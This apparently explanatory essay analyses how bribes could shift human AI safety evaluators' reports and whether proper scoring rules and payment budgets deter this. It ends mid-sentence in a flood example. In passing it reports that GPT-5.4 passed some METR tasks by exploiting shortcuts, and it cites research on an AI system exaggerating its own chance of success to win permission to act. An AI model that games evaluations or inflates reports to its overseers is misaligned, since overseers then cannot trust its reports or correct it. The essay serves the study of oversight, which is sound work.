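# Bribery of AI safety evaluators: what it costs to shift a report and whether accuracy payments can prevent it

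## Who evaluates AI systems, who might pay them, and how a report can be scored

AI safety evaluators are people and organisations that test AI systems they did not build and report on how safe those systems are. Developers, customers, insurers and regulators can use these reports to decide whether to release, buy, insure or allow a system, and large sums can depend on the decision. Bribery here means that an interested party pays an evaluator in order to change the decision that follows from the report. One possible defence is to pay evaluators for accuracy. The evaluator states a probability and, once the outcome is known, earns more if the probability fits it. Researchers have studied such payments since 1950, but mostly for forecasters who have no other reason to care what they forecast.

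### What evaluators do and what they report

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. It uses "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure outsiders that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. All of this work produces judgements that other people rely on, and a briber would want to buy those judgements.

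Several kinds of organisation evaluate AI systems. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or scheme. SecureBio tests whether models have knowledge relevant to biological weapons and how well safeguards restrict access to it. Some governments also have their own evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Much of what these evaluators can learn depends on what the developer lets them see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside teams early versions of GPT-5, in some cases with the safety mitigations removed, and letting several of them read the model's reasoning. For gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them. It then asked outsiders to review its method and results instead of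 repeating the experiment, because few groups outside the big laboratories have the equipment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An evaluator's findings usually support one of the three kinds of claim that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand some attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. All three depend on how the evaluator runs the tests and interprets the results. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model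 had passed some of the tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The UK AI Security Institute saw performance on its simulated cyberattacks improve by up to 59% when it let models use 100 million tokens (units of text a model processes) instead of 10 million.

METR and the Institute had good reasons for their choices, but the examples show how much discretion an evaluator has. Someone could make a model look less dangerous without inventing data, by using a smaller token budget or a stricter rule for which successes count. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose such choices. Disclosure makes this kind of bias easier to spot, but a reader still has to know what a reasonable choice would have been.

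### The decisions that follow

Evaluators' reports are used most directly in deciding whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes current practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) as a two-stage procedure. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators may check either stage. When they repeat a developer's tests, they tend to choose those with results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. A small change in the report can also affect the decision most when a result is close to a threshold.

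Developers mostly choose whether to involve outsiders. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes a system of safety testing that rests on voluntary cooperation. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding such testing, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

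Buyers can use the same reports. Few hospitals or government departments could test a frontier model themselves, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared outside assessment would mean none of them had to try. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats outside evaluators as crucial to how businesses and governments decide to adopt AI. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

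Insurers are further behind. Brundage and colleagues note that some exclude AI harms altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to quantify. Fortune (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to the lack of any trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. If evaluators supplied that basis, their reports would affect whether a developer could get insurance and at what price.

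Legal compliance is newer still. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting no earlier than January 1, 2028, to check that they meet its requirements for a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The final version of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes independent external evaluation mandatory, although dropping it was discussed during drafting (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). California and dozens of countries also want compulsory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A developer can ignore an unwelcome voluntary report more easily than a failed compulsory audit, so these laws make the evaluator's opinion more valuable,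 including to people who might want to bribe the evaluator.

### Who might offer a bribe

The developer is the most obvious party to pay an evaluator, because it wants a safer-looking report. A favourable report may let it release a system earlier, more widely, or with fewer costly restrictions. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure inside these companies, which compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own products are too risky to ship. Safety teams may be pressed to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside evaluation takes that judgement out of the company's hands, but the company might then try to influence the evaluator.

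A customer can also have a reason to push for a favorable report if it has already decided that it wants the product but needs approval from a regulator, an insurer or perhaps its own board. For example, a firm that has built its main service on one model could lose that service if the model failed a safety review. A customer that is still deciding whether to buy needs an accurate report.

A developer's rival wants the report to make the developer's system look worse. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers who pass rigorous audits will gain a competitive advantage, particularly in sales to governments and regulated industries. They sensibly offer this as a reason for companies to take part, but a competitor might pay to prevent a developer from gaining that advantage. A false alarm also does harm, because it can keep a useful system off the market or steer buyers towards a more dangerous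 one.

A rule that covers only the developer would miss some bribes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois Act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's pay depend on the results. Neither ban covers a payment from a rival or an eager customer.

### Bribes, conflicts of interest and fees

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) illustrates the difference between a conflict of interest and a bribe with a city that asks climate scientists how likely a severe flood is before it decides how much to spend on barriers. One scientist has a conflict of interest because they own property that would lose value if the city built barriers nearby, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Another has no stake until a construction company offers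 them a bribe, which gives them a reason to overstate it.

The same distinction applies to AI evaluation, though it can be hard to draw. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to work there, has a conflict of interest. If the developer promises the job in return for a good report, the job is a bribe. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Fair or not, this is an allegation of a conflict of interest rather than bribery, because it does not involve anyone paying for a particular result.

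The distinction matters because a briber can choose whether to pay. A construction company compares the cost of the bribe with what a larger barrier is worth to it, whereas the location of the scientist's house doesn't depend on any such calculation. The usual safeguards also work differently in the two cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. These are reasonable safeguards against the influence of shareholdings and hoped-for jobs, but they are weaker against a secret payment, because both sides have every reason not to disclose it.

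An ordinary fee is neither of these if the evaluator receives the same amount whatever it finds. OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio accepts money to cover its costs in some engagements with companies, refuses any that depends on its findings, and discloses the funding in its public reports. A fixed fee can still create a conflict of interest if the evaluator hopes the same client will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want people to urgently explore ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

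### Paying for accuracy

A fixed fee pays the evaluator the same amount whether the report is true or false, so an evaluator who takes a bribe loses nothing unless someone finds out. An accuracy payment is meant to make the evaluator lose money by filing a false report.

The tool is a proper scoring rule: a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from the probability the forecaster reported and from what later happened, so that an honest report earns the most on average. If every dishonest report earns strictly less, the rule is strictly proper. The claims in today's evaluation reports are mostly not probabilities, so whoever wants to score an evaluator this way has to ask for one. Suppose that the question is how likely it is that no serious incident occurs in the first year after release, and that everyone agrees on what would count as a serious incident, which is a big assumption. The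 evaluator then receives

payment = b(o·r − r²/2)

Here r is the reported probability of no serious incident, o is 1 if none occurs and 0 if one does, and b is the payment weight, a dollar amount that sets the scale of the payment.

Take b = $100,000 and an evaluator who, after testing the model, believes that the chance of a year without a serious incident is 0.9. With an honest report of 0.9, the evaluator receives $100,000 × (0.9 − 0.405) = $49,500 if the year passes quietly. If there is an incident, the payment is $100,000 × (0 − 0.405), so the evaluator owes $40,500. Weighted by the evaluator's own belief, the average is 0.9 × $49,500 − 0.1 × $40,500 = $40,500. Other reports bring in less:

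| Report r | Payment if no incident | Payment if incident | Expected payment when the true belief is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $37,500 | −$12,500 | $32,500 |
| 0.70 | $45,500 | −$24,500 | $38,500 |
| 0.90 | $49,500 | −$40,500 | $40,500 |
| 0.99 | $49,995 | −$49,005 | $40,095 |
| 1.00 | $50,000 | −$50,000 | $40,000 |

An evaluator who reports 0.99 gains $495 if nothing goes wrong that year and loses a further $8,505 if something does. If the odds are nine to one that nothing goes wrong, the evaluator loses an average of $405 by reporting 0.99.

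The result holds for values other than 0.9. An evaluator whose belief is q expects to receive b(q·r − r²/2) for reporting r. The slope of this payment in r is b(q − r), which is positive when r is below q, zero when r equals q, and negative when r is above q. The expected payment is therefore highest only at r = q.

The squared term gives evaluators a reason to report what they believe. A simpler scheme that pays $100,000 × r after a quiet year and $100,000 × (1 − r) after an incident would reward exaggeration. An evaluator who puts the chance of a quiet year at 0.9 would expect $82,000 from reporting 0.9 and $90,000 from reporting 1. A well-meaning payer could easily adopt this scheme because it looks like it rewards accuracy.

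Few evaluators would sign a contract under which they might owe their client $50,000. The payer can avoid this by adding $50,000 to every payment, so that none falls below zero. Because the addition is the same for every report, it doesn't change which report has the highest expected payment. Wüthrich and colleagues use a fixed addition in their flood example, where the city has $5 million to spend on 20 experts. An expert who puts the chance of a severe flood at 90% receives about $124,600 if the flood comes and about $49,600 if it does not.

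Deciding who should make the payment is harder. An accuracy payment depends on what the evaluator reports, so a developer that is barred from tying an auditor's pay to the results might also be barred from offering one, even though the payment is meant to do the opposite of a bribe.

So far the evaluator's only income has been the accuracy payment. Now suppose that a developer also offers the evaluator in the table a bribe that grows with how widely a regulator allows the model to be released, and that the regulator relies on the evaluator's report. The accuracy payment is highest at the honest report of 0.9, but the bribe rises as the report becomes more favorable. A rival could make the opposite offer. Wüthrich and colleagues prove theorems about this situation, in which the briber pays for a decision that the evaluator can influence only by reporting a probability. The questions are whether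 honesty still earns the evaluator the most and, if not, how far the report will move and how large the accuracy payments would have to be to deter the briber.

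## Theory: what it costs to move one evaluator's report

A briber has to compensate an evaluator for the accuracy payment the evaluator expects to lose by filing a false report. If the evaluator cares only about average income and runs no risk of exposure, the smallest bribe that works is just over that loss.

### The price of a shift

With the payment b(o·r − r²/2), known as the quadratic rule, an evaluator whose belief is q expects b(q·r − r²/2) from reporting r and b·q²/2 from reporting honestly. The difference is the price:

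smallest bribe = b·q²/2 − b(q·r − r²/2) = b(q − r)²/2

With a payment weight of b = $1 million, it costs $80,000 to move a report from 0.50 to 0.90, $1,250 to move one from 0.90 to 0.95, and about $40 to move one from 0.99 to 0.999. These dollar figures and those in the examples that follow come from the formulas, and nobody has measured them.

The $1,250 is an average of two much larger amounts. An evaluator who reports 0.95 instead of 0.90 receives $3,750 more if the year passes without an incident and owes $46,250 more if there is one. So a corrupt evaluator keeps the bribe and, nine times out of ten, also earns a larger accuracy payment than an honest report would have earned. A risk-averse evaluator would want more than $1,250, because the higher report widens the gap between the payments with and without an incident. The same evaluator would accept less than $1,250 from a rival who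 wanted the report lowered to 0.85.

Other proper scoring rules have their own version of this formula. The expected payment for honest reports, plotted against the evaluator's belief, is a curve that bends upwards. If the evaluator always reported r, the expected payment would follow the straight line that touches the curve at r. At the true belief q, the line lies below the curve, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) identifies this gap, called a Bregman divergence, as the expected loss from the false report. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) uses the divergence to calculate how much an AI system expects to lose by exaggerating when it reports its own chance of success and wants permission to act. That loss is the payment weight times the divergence, as it is here.

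### Why small shifts are almost free

Under the quadratic rule, a shift one tenth as large costs one hundredth as much. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.60 but reports 0.65, which raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425, or about 1%. The expected score peaks at the honest report and is nearly flat around it, so a small shift in either direction lowers it very little.

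The briber's gain need not level off in the same way. Suppose that a developer gains $500 for every percentage point that the evaluator adds to an honest report of 0.90, and that b is again $1 million:

| Report | Developer's gain | Smallest bribe | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | $500 | $50 | $450 |
| 0.93 | $1,500 | $450 | $1,050 |
| 0.95 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 0.97 | $3,500 | $2,450 | $1,050 |
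| 1.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The developer profits most by buying a shift of five points. In general, the most profitable shift is s/b, where s is the developer's gain per unit of report (here $50,000 for a move from 0 to 1) and b is the payment weight. Doubling the payment weight halves the shift, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. Wüthrich and colleagues explain that, close to the true belief, the slope of the outside gain always exceeds the slope of the accuracy loss. Lovén and Tarkoma extend the result to other smooth scoring rules, where a small stake moves the report by roughly the slope of the gain divided by the curvature of the score.

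Moving one evaluator's report can cost very little when many evaluators share one budget. In the flood example, each of the 20 experts has a payment weight of only about $83,000. Moving one expert from 0.90 to 0.95 would cost $104 and add $250,000 to the city's spending on barriers. A construction company would find that worthwhile even on a thin profit margin if it could pay for that shift alone. In Wüthrich and colleagues' model, however, it must promise the expert a share of the whole project. This is much more expensive, which is why a large enough budget can deter bribery altogether.

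A proper scoring rule based only on whether an incident happened cannot have a sharp peak at the honest report for every possible belief. Such a peak would make even a tiny lie cost the evaluator an amount proportional to the lie's size. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a payment with this kind of peak can work for a market operator whose score depends on the distance between the bids it reports and the true bids. The payer can't score an evaluator this way because nobody can observe the evaluator's true belief.

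### The logarithmic rule

The main alternative to the quadratic rule pays b·ln(r) if there is no incident and b·ln(1 − r) if there is one. An evaluator who believes q and reports r then expects to lose

b × [q·ln(q/r) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

The term in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the probability r fits an event that happens with probability q. It is zero only when r equals q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) lists it as the divergence for the logarithmic rule.

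The last column below makes the two rules more comparable by limiting reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 and lowering b to about $145,000. The highest and lowest possible payments are then $1 million apart, as under the quadratic rule.

| Shift | Quadratic, b = $1 million | Logarithmic, b = $1 million | Logarithmic, same range of payments as quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | $80,000 | $510,800 | $74,000 |
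| 0.90 to 0.50 | $80,000 | $368,100 | $53,300 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | $1,250 | $20,700 | $2,990 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | $40 | $14,100 | $2,040 |

With equal payment weights, the logarithmic rule looks far stronger than the quadratic rule, but much of its advantage comes from larger payments. When both rules have the same payment range, large shifts cost slightly less to buy under the logarithmic rule, while the shift from 0.99 to 0.999 still costs about 50 times more. This is because the logarithmic rule depends on ratios, and that shift cuts the stated chance of an incident tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which could easily change a decision about a catastrophic risk. Under the quadratic rule, it counts as a change of less than one percentage point.

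The cost of a bribe also depends on the direction of the lie. Under the logarithmic rule, a rival who wants to lower a report from 0.90 to 0.50 pays less than a developer who wants to raise one from 0.50 to 0.90. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by the statistician Leonard Savage that, for yes-or-no events, only quadratic-type rules can make the cost equal in both directions.

Penalties under the logarithmic rule have no limit. With b = $1 million, an evaluator who honestly reports 0.99 owes $4.6 million if an incident follows. At 0.999 the debt is $6.9 million, and at 0.9999 it is $9.2 million. A report of 1 that turns out wrong scores minus infinity. No bribe can therefore buy false certainty, but bad luck could ruin an honest evaluator, and no fixed addition to the payments can cover an unlimited loss. Bankruptcy would limit what the evaluator pays, so an evaluator with little to lose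 could still exaggerate cheaply. Limiting the allowed reports, as in the last column, keeps the debts finite, but an evaluator who thinks the risk is below 1 in 1,000 then cannot say so.

Small shifts are cheap under the logarithmic rule too. Even with b = $1 million, moving a report from 0.99 to 0.991 costs only $54.

### Cancelling a known interest

If the payer knows what the evaluator stands to gain from the decision, it can subtract that gain from the accuracy payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this a compensation rule. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor books it. The mayor can pay the forecaster under a proper scoring rule and deduct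 the value of the kickback if the hall is booked. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster is left with only the proper score, which rewards honesty. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision.

Suppose a regulator approves a model only if the evaluator reports at least 0.95. The evaluator believes 0.90 and owns shares that will gain $20,000 if the regulator approves. With b = $1 million, reporting 0.95 costs the evaluator $1,250 in expected accuracy payments but earns it $20,000 on the shares. If the regulator deducts $20,000 from the payment whenever it approves, this cancels the gain on the shares, and reporting 0.95 leaves the evaluator with an expected loss of $1,250.

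If the regulator underestimates the gain on the shares and deducts only $15,000, the evaluator still gains $5,000 from approval, and even one who believed only 0.85 would do no worse by reporting 0.95. If the regulator overestimates the gain and deducts $25,000, approval leaves the evaluator $5,000 worse off, and one who believes 0.96 would rather report slightly less than 0.95 and lose about $50 in accuracy payments.

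Boutilier shows that if the payer knows each of the expert's possible gains to within a range of width δ, a false report can earn the expert at most 2δ. The limit falls to δ if the payer estimates every gain at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint, because it then cannot guess high for one decision and low for another. Under the quadratic rule, the limit of δ means the report can move by at most √(2δ/b). With δ = $5,000 and b = $1 million, that is 0.10, the same as the move from 0.85 to 0.95. The payer can also concentrate the accuracy penalties near the reports at which the decision changes, because a lie that doesn't change the decision doesn't harm the payer.

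These limits are useful for a disclosed shareholding but offer little protection against a secret bribe, because the briber can choose the bribe's size after seeing the compensation rule. If the regulator deducted $20,000 from every evaluator in case they had been bribed, a briber could add $20,000 to the offer, while honest evaluators would have a new reason to understate the model's safety. Similarly, Lovén and Tarkoma can set an approval threshold that allows for exaggeration only if they know how much approval is worth to whoever makes the report.

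Compensation can also be expensive. An expert who expects to get the decision they prefer anyway may decline to give a forecast unless the payer makes up the difference. In the worst case, the payer must be ready to offer as much as the expert would gain from one decision rather than another. Boutilier suggests choosing experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the payer's. For safety evaluation, it would usually be simpler to hire someone who owns no shares.

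### Detection, prosecution and reputation

The price formula covers only the lost accuracy payment. An evaluator who takes a bribe also risks prosecution, fines and the loss of future work. If π is the chance that someone exposes the bribe and L is what exposure would cost the evaluator, the price becomes

smallest bribe = b(q − r)²/2 + π·L

If exposure has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $10 million, the second term is $100,000. The price of moving a report from 0.90 to 0.95 then rises from $1,250 to $101,250. Even the smallest shift costs over $100,000, so the developer who could gain at most $5,000 would not pay for one.

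This works because the chance of exposure in the example does not depend on the size of the lie. That is plausible if investigators find a bank transfer or a colleague reports the bribe, but much less so if they have to infer the lie from the forecast itself. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models audits in which the chance of detection grows with the distance between the report and the truth. If that chance is half the squared distance, as in one version, a $10 million penalty adds only $12,500 to the price of moving a report from 0.90 to 0.95, and about $405 to the price of moving it from 0.99 to 0.999. Such an audit has the same effect as a larger payment weight, so small lies still cost the briber almost nothing.

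Chan acknowledges that the model assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can reveal a shift, but only slowly. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of outcomes needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the shift requires about four times as many. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 150 comparable forecasts to distinguish an evaluator who reports 0.95 when the true chance is 0.90 from an honest one. At ten forecasts a year, that would take 15 years, so an investigator would do better to look for evidence of the payment than for errors in the forecasts.

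Reputation is the hardest factor to quantify, and it may not raise the required bribe at all. Exposure would presumably drive away clients who want accurate reports. But if developers choose their own evaluators and prefer lenient ones, a favorable report that nobody exposes could bring the evaluator more work, so the evaluator might accept a smaller bribe. Bribes paid in other inspection trades reflect all of these factors together, so we cannot use them to isolate the effect of an accuracy payment.

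The briber may also face prosecution. This reduces the briber's expected gain from paying, but does not change how much the evaluator needs to receive.

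## Theory: the payment budget at which a briber gives up

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that a large enough budget for accuracy payments stops bribery when the briber has to promise evaluators a share of the whole decision, such as 1% of everything a city spends on flood barriers. The briber then does best to offer nothing, and every evaluator reports honestly, even though a small lie would cost an evaluator almost nothing in lost accuracy payments. The result depends on this form of bribe, and no finite budget can guarantee it when evaluators have conflicts of interest.

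### The players and the order of moves

The model has a payer, n evaluators and a briber. The payer must make a decision A, a non-negative number such as the amount a city spends on flood barriers. The right amount depends on whether some event will happen, such as a severe flood within five years. Each evaluator has private evidence about the event and forms a belief q between 0 and 1.

If the payer knew these beliefs, it would choose f(Q), where Q stands for all the beliefs and f is the target decision function. It sees only the reports, R, so before anyone reports, it commits to a decision rule F, which turns the reports into a decision, and to a payment for each evaluator that depends on the reports and on whether the event happens. The payments must be strictly proper and nonnegative, and their total can never exceed the payment budget β. The payer may use f as the decision rule or choose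 a different rule that reacts less to the reports.

The game then runs as follows:

1. Each evaluator sees their own evidence. The briber learns how much it gains from the decision and which evaluators it can reach.
2. The briber offers each of those evaluators a share of the decision. Each evaluator sees their own offer.
3. The evaluators send in their reports.
4. The payer applies the decision rule.
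5. The event happens or does not, and the payer makes the accuracy payments.

If the briber promises an evaluator a share C of A, the evaluator receives the accuracy payment plus C·A. The briber is left with (v − C)·A, where v is its stake and C here is the total of all the shares it promised. For example, a construction company that makes a 5% profit on barriers has v = 0.05. If it promises one expert a share of 0.01, then for every $1 million the city spends, the expert receives $10,000 and the company keeps $40,000 of its $50,000 profit. The company pays after the city has decided, as Wüthrich and colleagues specify in an earlier draft. It owes the expert 1% of all the spending, including what the city would have spent without a bribe.

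Everyone in the model cares only about average income, and nobody fears prosecution. The briber and the evaluators know the payer's rules and how likely each kind of evidence is. The payer doesn't need to know these likelihoods, which makes the results more useful, because a city, for example, could hardly list all the data that climate scientists might have.

### Measuring how strongly a decision reacts

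The payment budget has to be larger when the decision reacts more strongly to reports. Wüthrich and colleagues measure this reaction with a thought experiment. Start from any set of beliefs and pick k of the n evaluators. Going through them in random order, change each one's belief once, by no more than δ, and write down how far f moves each time, whether up or down. Then add up the movements. Λ(k, δ) is the largest average total that any choice of starting beliefs and changes can produce. The sensitivity of f is

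Δ = the largest value of Λ(k, δ)² / (δ · k · ln(3k)) over all k and δ

Because Λ is squared, a decision that reacts twice as strongly has four times the sensitivity. Sensitivity is zero only if f does not depend on the evaluators' beliefs.

In the flood example, the city wants to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the experts' average belief. One expert who changes their belief by δ moves the spending by $100δ/n million, so k experts move it by $100kδ/n million. The formula is largest when all n experts change their beliefs from one extreme to the other, which gives Δ = 10,000/(n·ln(3n)). For 20 experts, Δ is about 122.

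The theorems that guarantee a limit on manipulation use a related quantity, differentiable sensitivity. Let s(x) be the steepest slope that f can have in one evaluator's report when that report is x, whatever the others report, and let S be the integral of s(x) from 0 to 1. Then

∇ = m × (the largest S of any evaluator) × (the steepest slope of f anywhere)

where m is the number of evaluators whose reports can affect the decision. This is finite only if f has no jumps, so it excludes a pass/fail certificate. In the flood example, the slope is 100/n everywhere and S is also 100/n, so ∇ = n × 100/n × 100/n = 10,000/n. For 20 experts, that is 500.

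### Why conflicts of interest always leave some error

Suppose first that there is no briber, but that some experts own property or shares whose value depends on the decision. Let γ be the total of these outside interests per unit of the decision, counting gains and losses alike. Wüthrich and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, whatever decision rule and payments the payer chooses, there are beliefs and interests for which every equilibrium has an error of at least

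|F(R) − f(Q)| ≥ (1/16) × (γ/β) × Δ

minus a correction that becomes negligible when γ is small. Doubling the budget halves this minimum error, but only an infinite budget would remove it.

The proof shows that small lies cost the evaluator little under every possible payment scheme. It divides an interval of possible reports into J equal steps. Under any proper scoring rule, the average penalty for lying by one step, counting lies in both directions, is 1/J² of the penalty for lying across the whole interval. The decision must change somewhere along the interval, and the average change per step is 1/J of the total. With enough steps, an interested evaluator gains more from the change in the decision than they lose in accuracy payments. The payer cannot prevent this with enormous penalties, because payments must stay between zero and β.

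The payer can't avoid the problem by using a decision rule F that reacts less than f. If F stays close to f, it reacts almost as strongly, so someone can gain by manipulating it. If F differs a lot from f, the decision is wrong even when everyone is honest. Either way, the error is at least as large as the theorem states.

### Paying more where reports matter

The quadratic rule penalizes a five-point lie equally wherever it occurs. That wastes money if the decision changes only over part of the range of reports. For example, a city that would build the largest barrier at any probability above 0.6 gains little by paying experts to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9. The adaptive-payment mechanism of Wüthrich and colleagues increases the penalties for lies in the range where the decision changes most with the report.

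The payer uses the target decision function itself as the decision rule. For each evaluator who can affect the decision, it works out the slope s(x) at every possible report x and sets a weight

w(x) = s(x) + S

Adding S keeps the weight above zero everywhere. Even a lie that could not change the decision then costs the evaluator something, as a strictly proper rule requires. The evaluator who reports r receives

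payment = β/(3m) × [∫₀ʳ w(x)(o − x) dx / ∫₀¹ w(x) dx + 1]

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The first integral can be read as a series of small bets. As an evaluator raises their report from 0, they take on a bet at each x they pass, which wins w(x)·(1 − x) if the event happens and loses w(x)·x if it does not. This bet is fair for someone who thinks the probability is exactly x. An evaluator with belief q therefore wants every bet below q and none above it, so they do best to report q. This is true for any positive weights, so the payer can make the bets larger where the decision is steep.

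In the rest of the formula, dividing by the total weight fixes the overall size of the bets, the added 1 prevents negative payments, and β/(3m) keeps the total within the budget. Evaluators who cannot affect the decision receive a smaller quadratic payment so they also have a reason to be honest.

For an evaluator who believes q and reports r, the expected payment changes with the report at a rate of

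β/(6m) × (1 + s(r)/S) × (q − r)

Under the plain quadratic rule, this rate is b(q − r). The mechanism therefore works like a quadratic rule whose payment weight varies with the report. It spreads half of the incentive evenly over all reports, and the other half follows the slope of the decision.

Suppose there is one evaluator, β is $6 million, and the decision rises steadily between reports of 0.85 and 0.95 but is flat elsewhere. The effective payment weight is then $11 million inside that range and $1 million outside it. If the decision instead rose steadily across all reports from 0 to 1, the weight would be $2 million everywhere.

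| Lie | Expected loss with even weights | Expected loss with adaptive payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.91 | $100 | $550 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The lie at 0.50 is now cheaper, but it does not affect the decision. The lie at 0.90 costs more than five times as much as before.

These payments limit how far an interested evaluator will go. An evaluator with an outside interest C raises or lowers their report until a further change would cost as much in accuracy payments as it gained through the decision. The gain from a further change is at most |C|·s(r). The cost is at least β/(6m) × s(r)/S × |q − r|. Both contain s(r), so the slope cancels out and leaves

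|q − r| ≤ 6·m·|C|·S/β

A steep section of the decision gives the evaluator more reason to lie, and the payments there increase to match. Multiplying the largest possible lie by the steepest slope of f, and adding up over all evaluators, gives Theorem 2:

|F(R) − f(Q)| ≤ 6 × (γ/β) × ∇

This holds even if the evaluators have not settled into an equilibrium, as long as each does what is best for them given some belief about what the others will do, and expects the others to do the same.

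For example, suppose that β is $5 million and that each of the 20 flood experts gains $500 for every extra $1 million the city spends, so γ = 0.01. Each expert then reports a probability three percentage points too high, and the city spends $3 million too much. By Theorem 2, the error could not exceed $6 million. By Theorem 1, no other payment scheme with the same budget could guarantee an error below about $15,000.

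Those limits are 400 times apart, but they depend on the budget, the outside interest and the decision in nearly the same way. Wüthrich and colleagues show this for decision functions that rise in a straight line with the average report and are flat beyond certain points. For these functions, both limits are proportional to γ/β × αℓ²/m, apart from constants and a logarithm of m. Here ℓ is the slope of the decision and α is how far from a central value a report can go before the payer ignores the excess. The payer can therefore reduce manipulation by paying more, consulting more evaluators, reacting less strongly to the average report, or capping the influence of extreme reports. However, a cap would also reduce the influence of an honest evaluator with unusually alarming evidence.

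### Why a large enough budget stops bribes

Now suppose that the outside interests come from a briber. Without a bribe, the briber earns v·f(Q). If it promises shares that add up to C, it earns (v − C)·F(R). The difference is

gain from bribing = (v − C) × (F(R) − f(Q)) − C × f(Q)

The briber keeps its remaining share of any increase in the decision, but it gives up C × f(Q) on the part that would have happened anyway. An evaluator responds to a promised share just as they would to an outside interest of the same size. By Theorem 2, the decision therefore increases by at most 6·C·∇/β. Since f(Q) is at least min f, the smallest decision that the payer would ever take,

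gain from bribing ≤ C × [(v − C) × 6∇/β − min f]

For any C above zero, the bracket is less than 6v∇/β − min f. Bribing therefore always loses money if

β/v ≥ 6∇ / min f

This is Theorem 5. With a budget of that size, adaptive payments lead every evaluator to report honestly and the payer to take exactly the decision it wanted.

A conflict of interest differs from a bribe because nobody has to decide whether it is worth paying for. The 20 experts in the previous example would still make the city overspend by $3 million. To create the same incentives itself, a construction company would have to promise the experts 1% of the project's total budget. If the city would have spent $120 million anyway, the company would pay $1.23 million in bribes to win $3 million of extra work, on which it would make a profit of $150,000.

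The same comparison explains why even a small lie from one expert is so expensive to buy. With a $5 million budget, raising the report from 0.90 to 0.95 costs the expert only $104, but to make 0.95 the expert's best report, the company must promise about 0.083% of the project. If the other 19 experts also report 0.90, the city spends $120.25 million, and the company owes the expert about $100,000. The lie increases spending by $250,000 and the company's profit by $12,500. The expert would have accepted a few hundred dollars in cash, but in the model the company cannot offer a fixed sum.

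Wüthrich and colleagues also prove that a budget can be too small for any scheme to work. By Theorem 4, if

β/v ≤ Δ / (16 · max f)

then for every decision rule and every set of proper payments, there are beliefs for which the decision is wrong in every equilibrium. Here max f is the largest decision that the payer would ever take.

When the bribe is very small, offering a share C to the right evaluator can move the decision by roughly C·Δ/(16β), which is worth v times that amount to the briber. The share costs the briber at most about C·max f. Both the gain and the cost are proportional to C, so making the bribe smaller does not change which is larger, and the briber will pay if the first dollar of bribery is profitable.

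### The flood barrier

In the flood example, the city spends between $30 million and $130 million, and a construction company makes a 5% profit. The condition in Theorem 5 becomes

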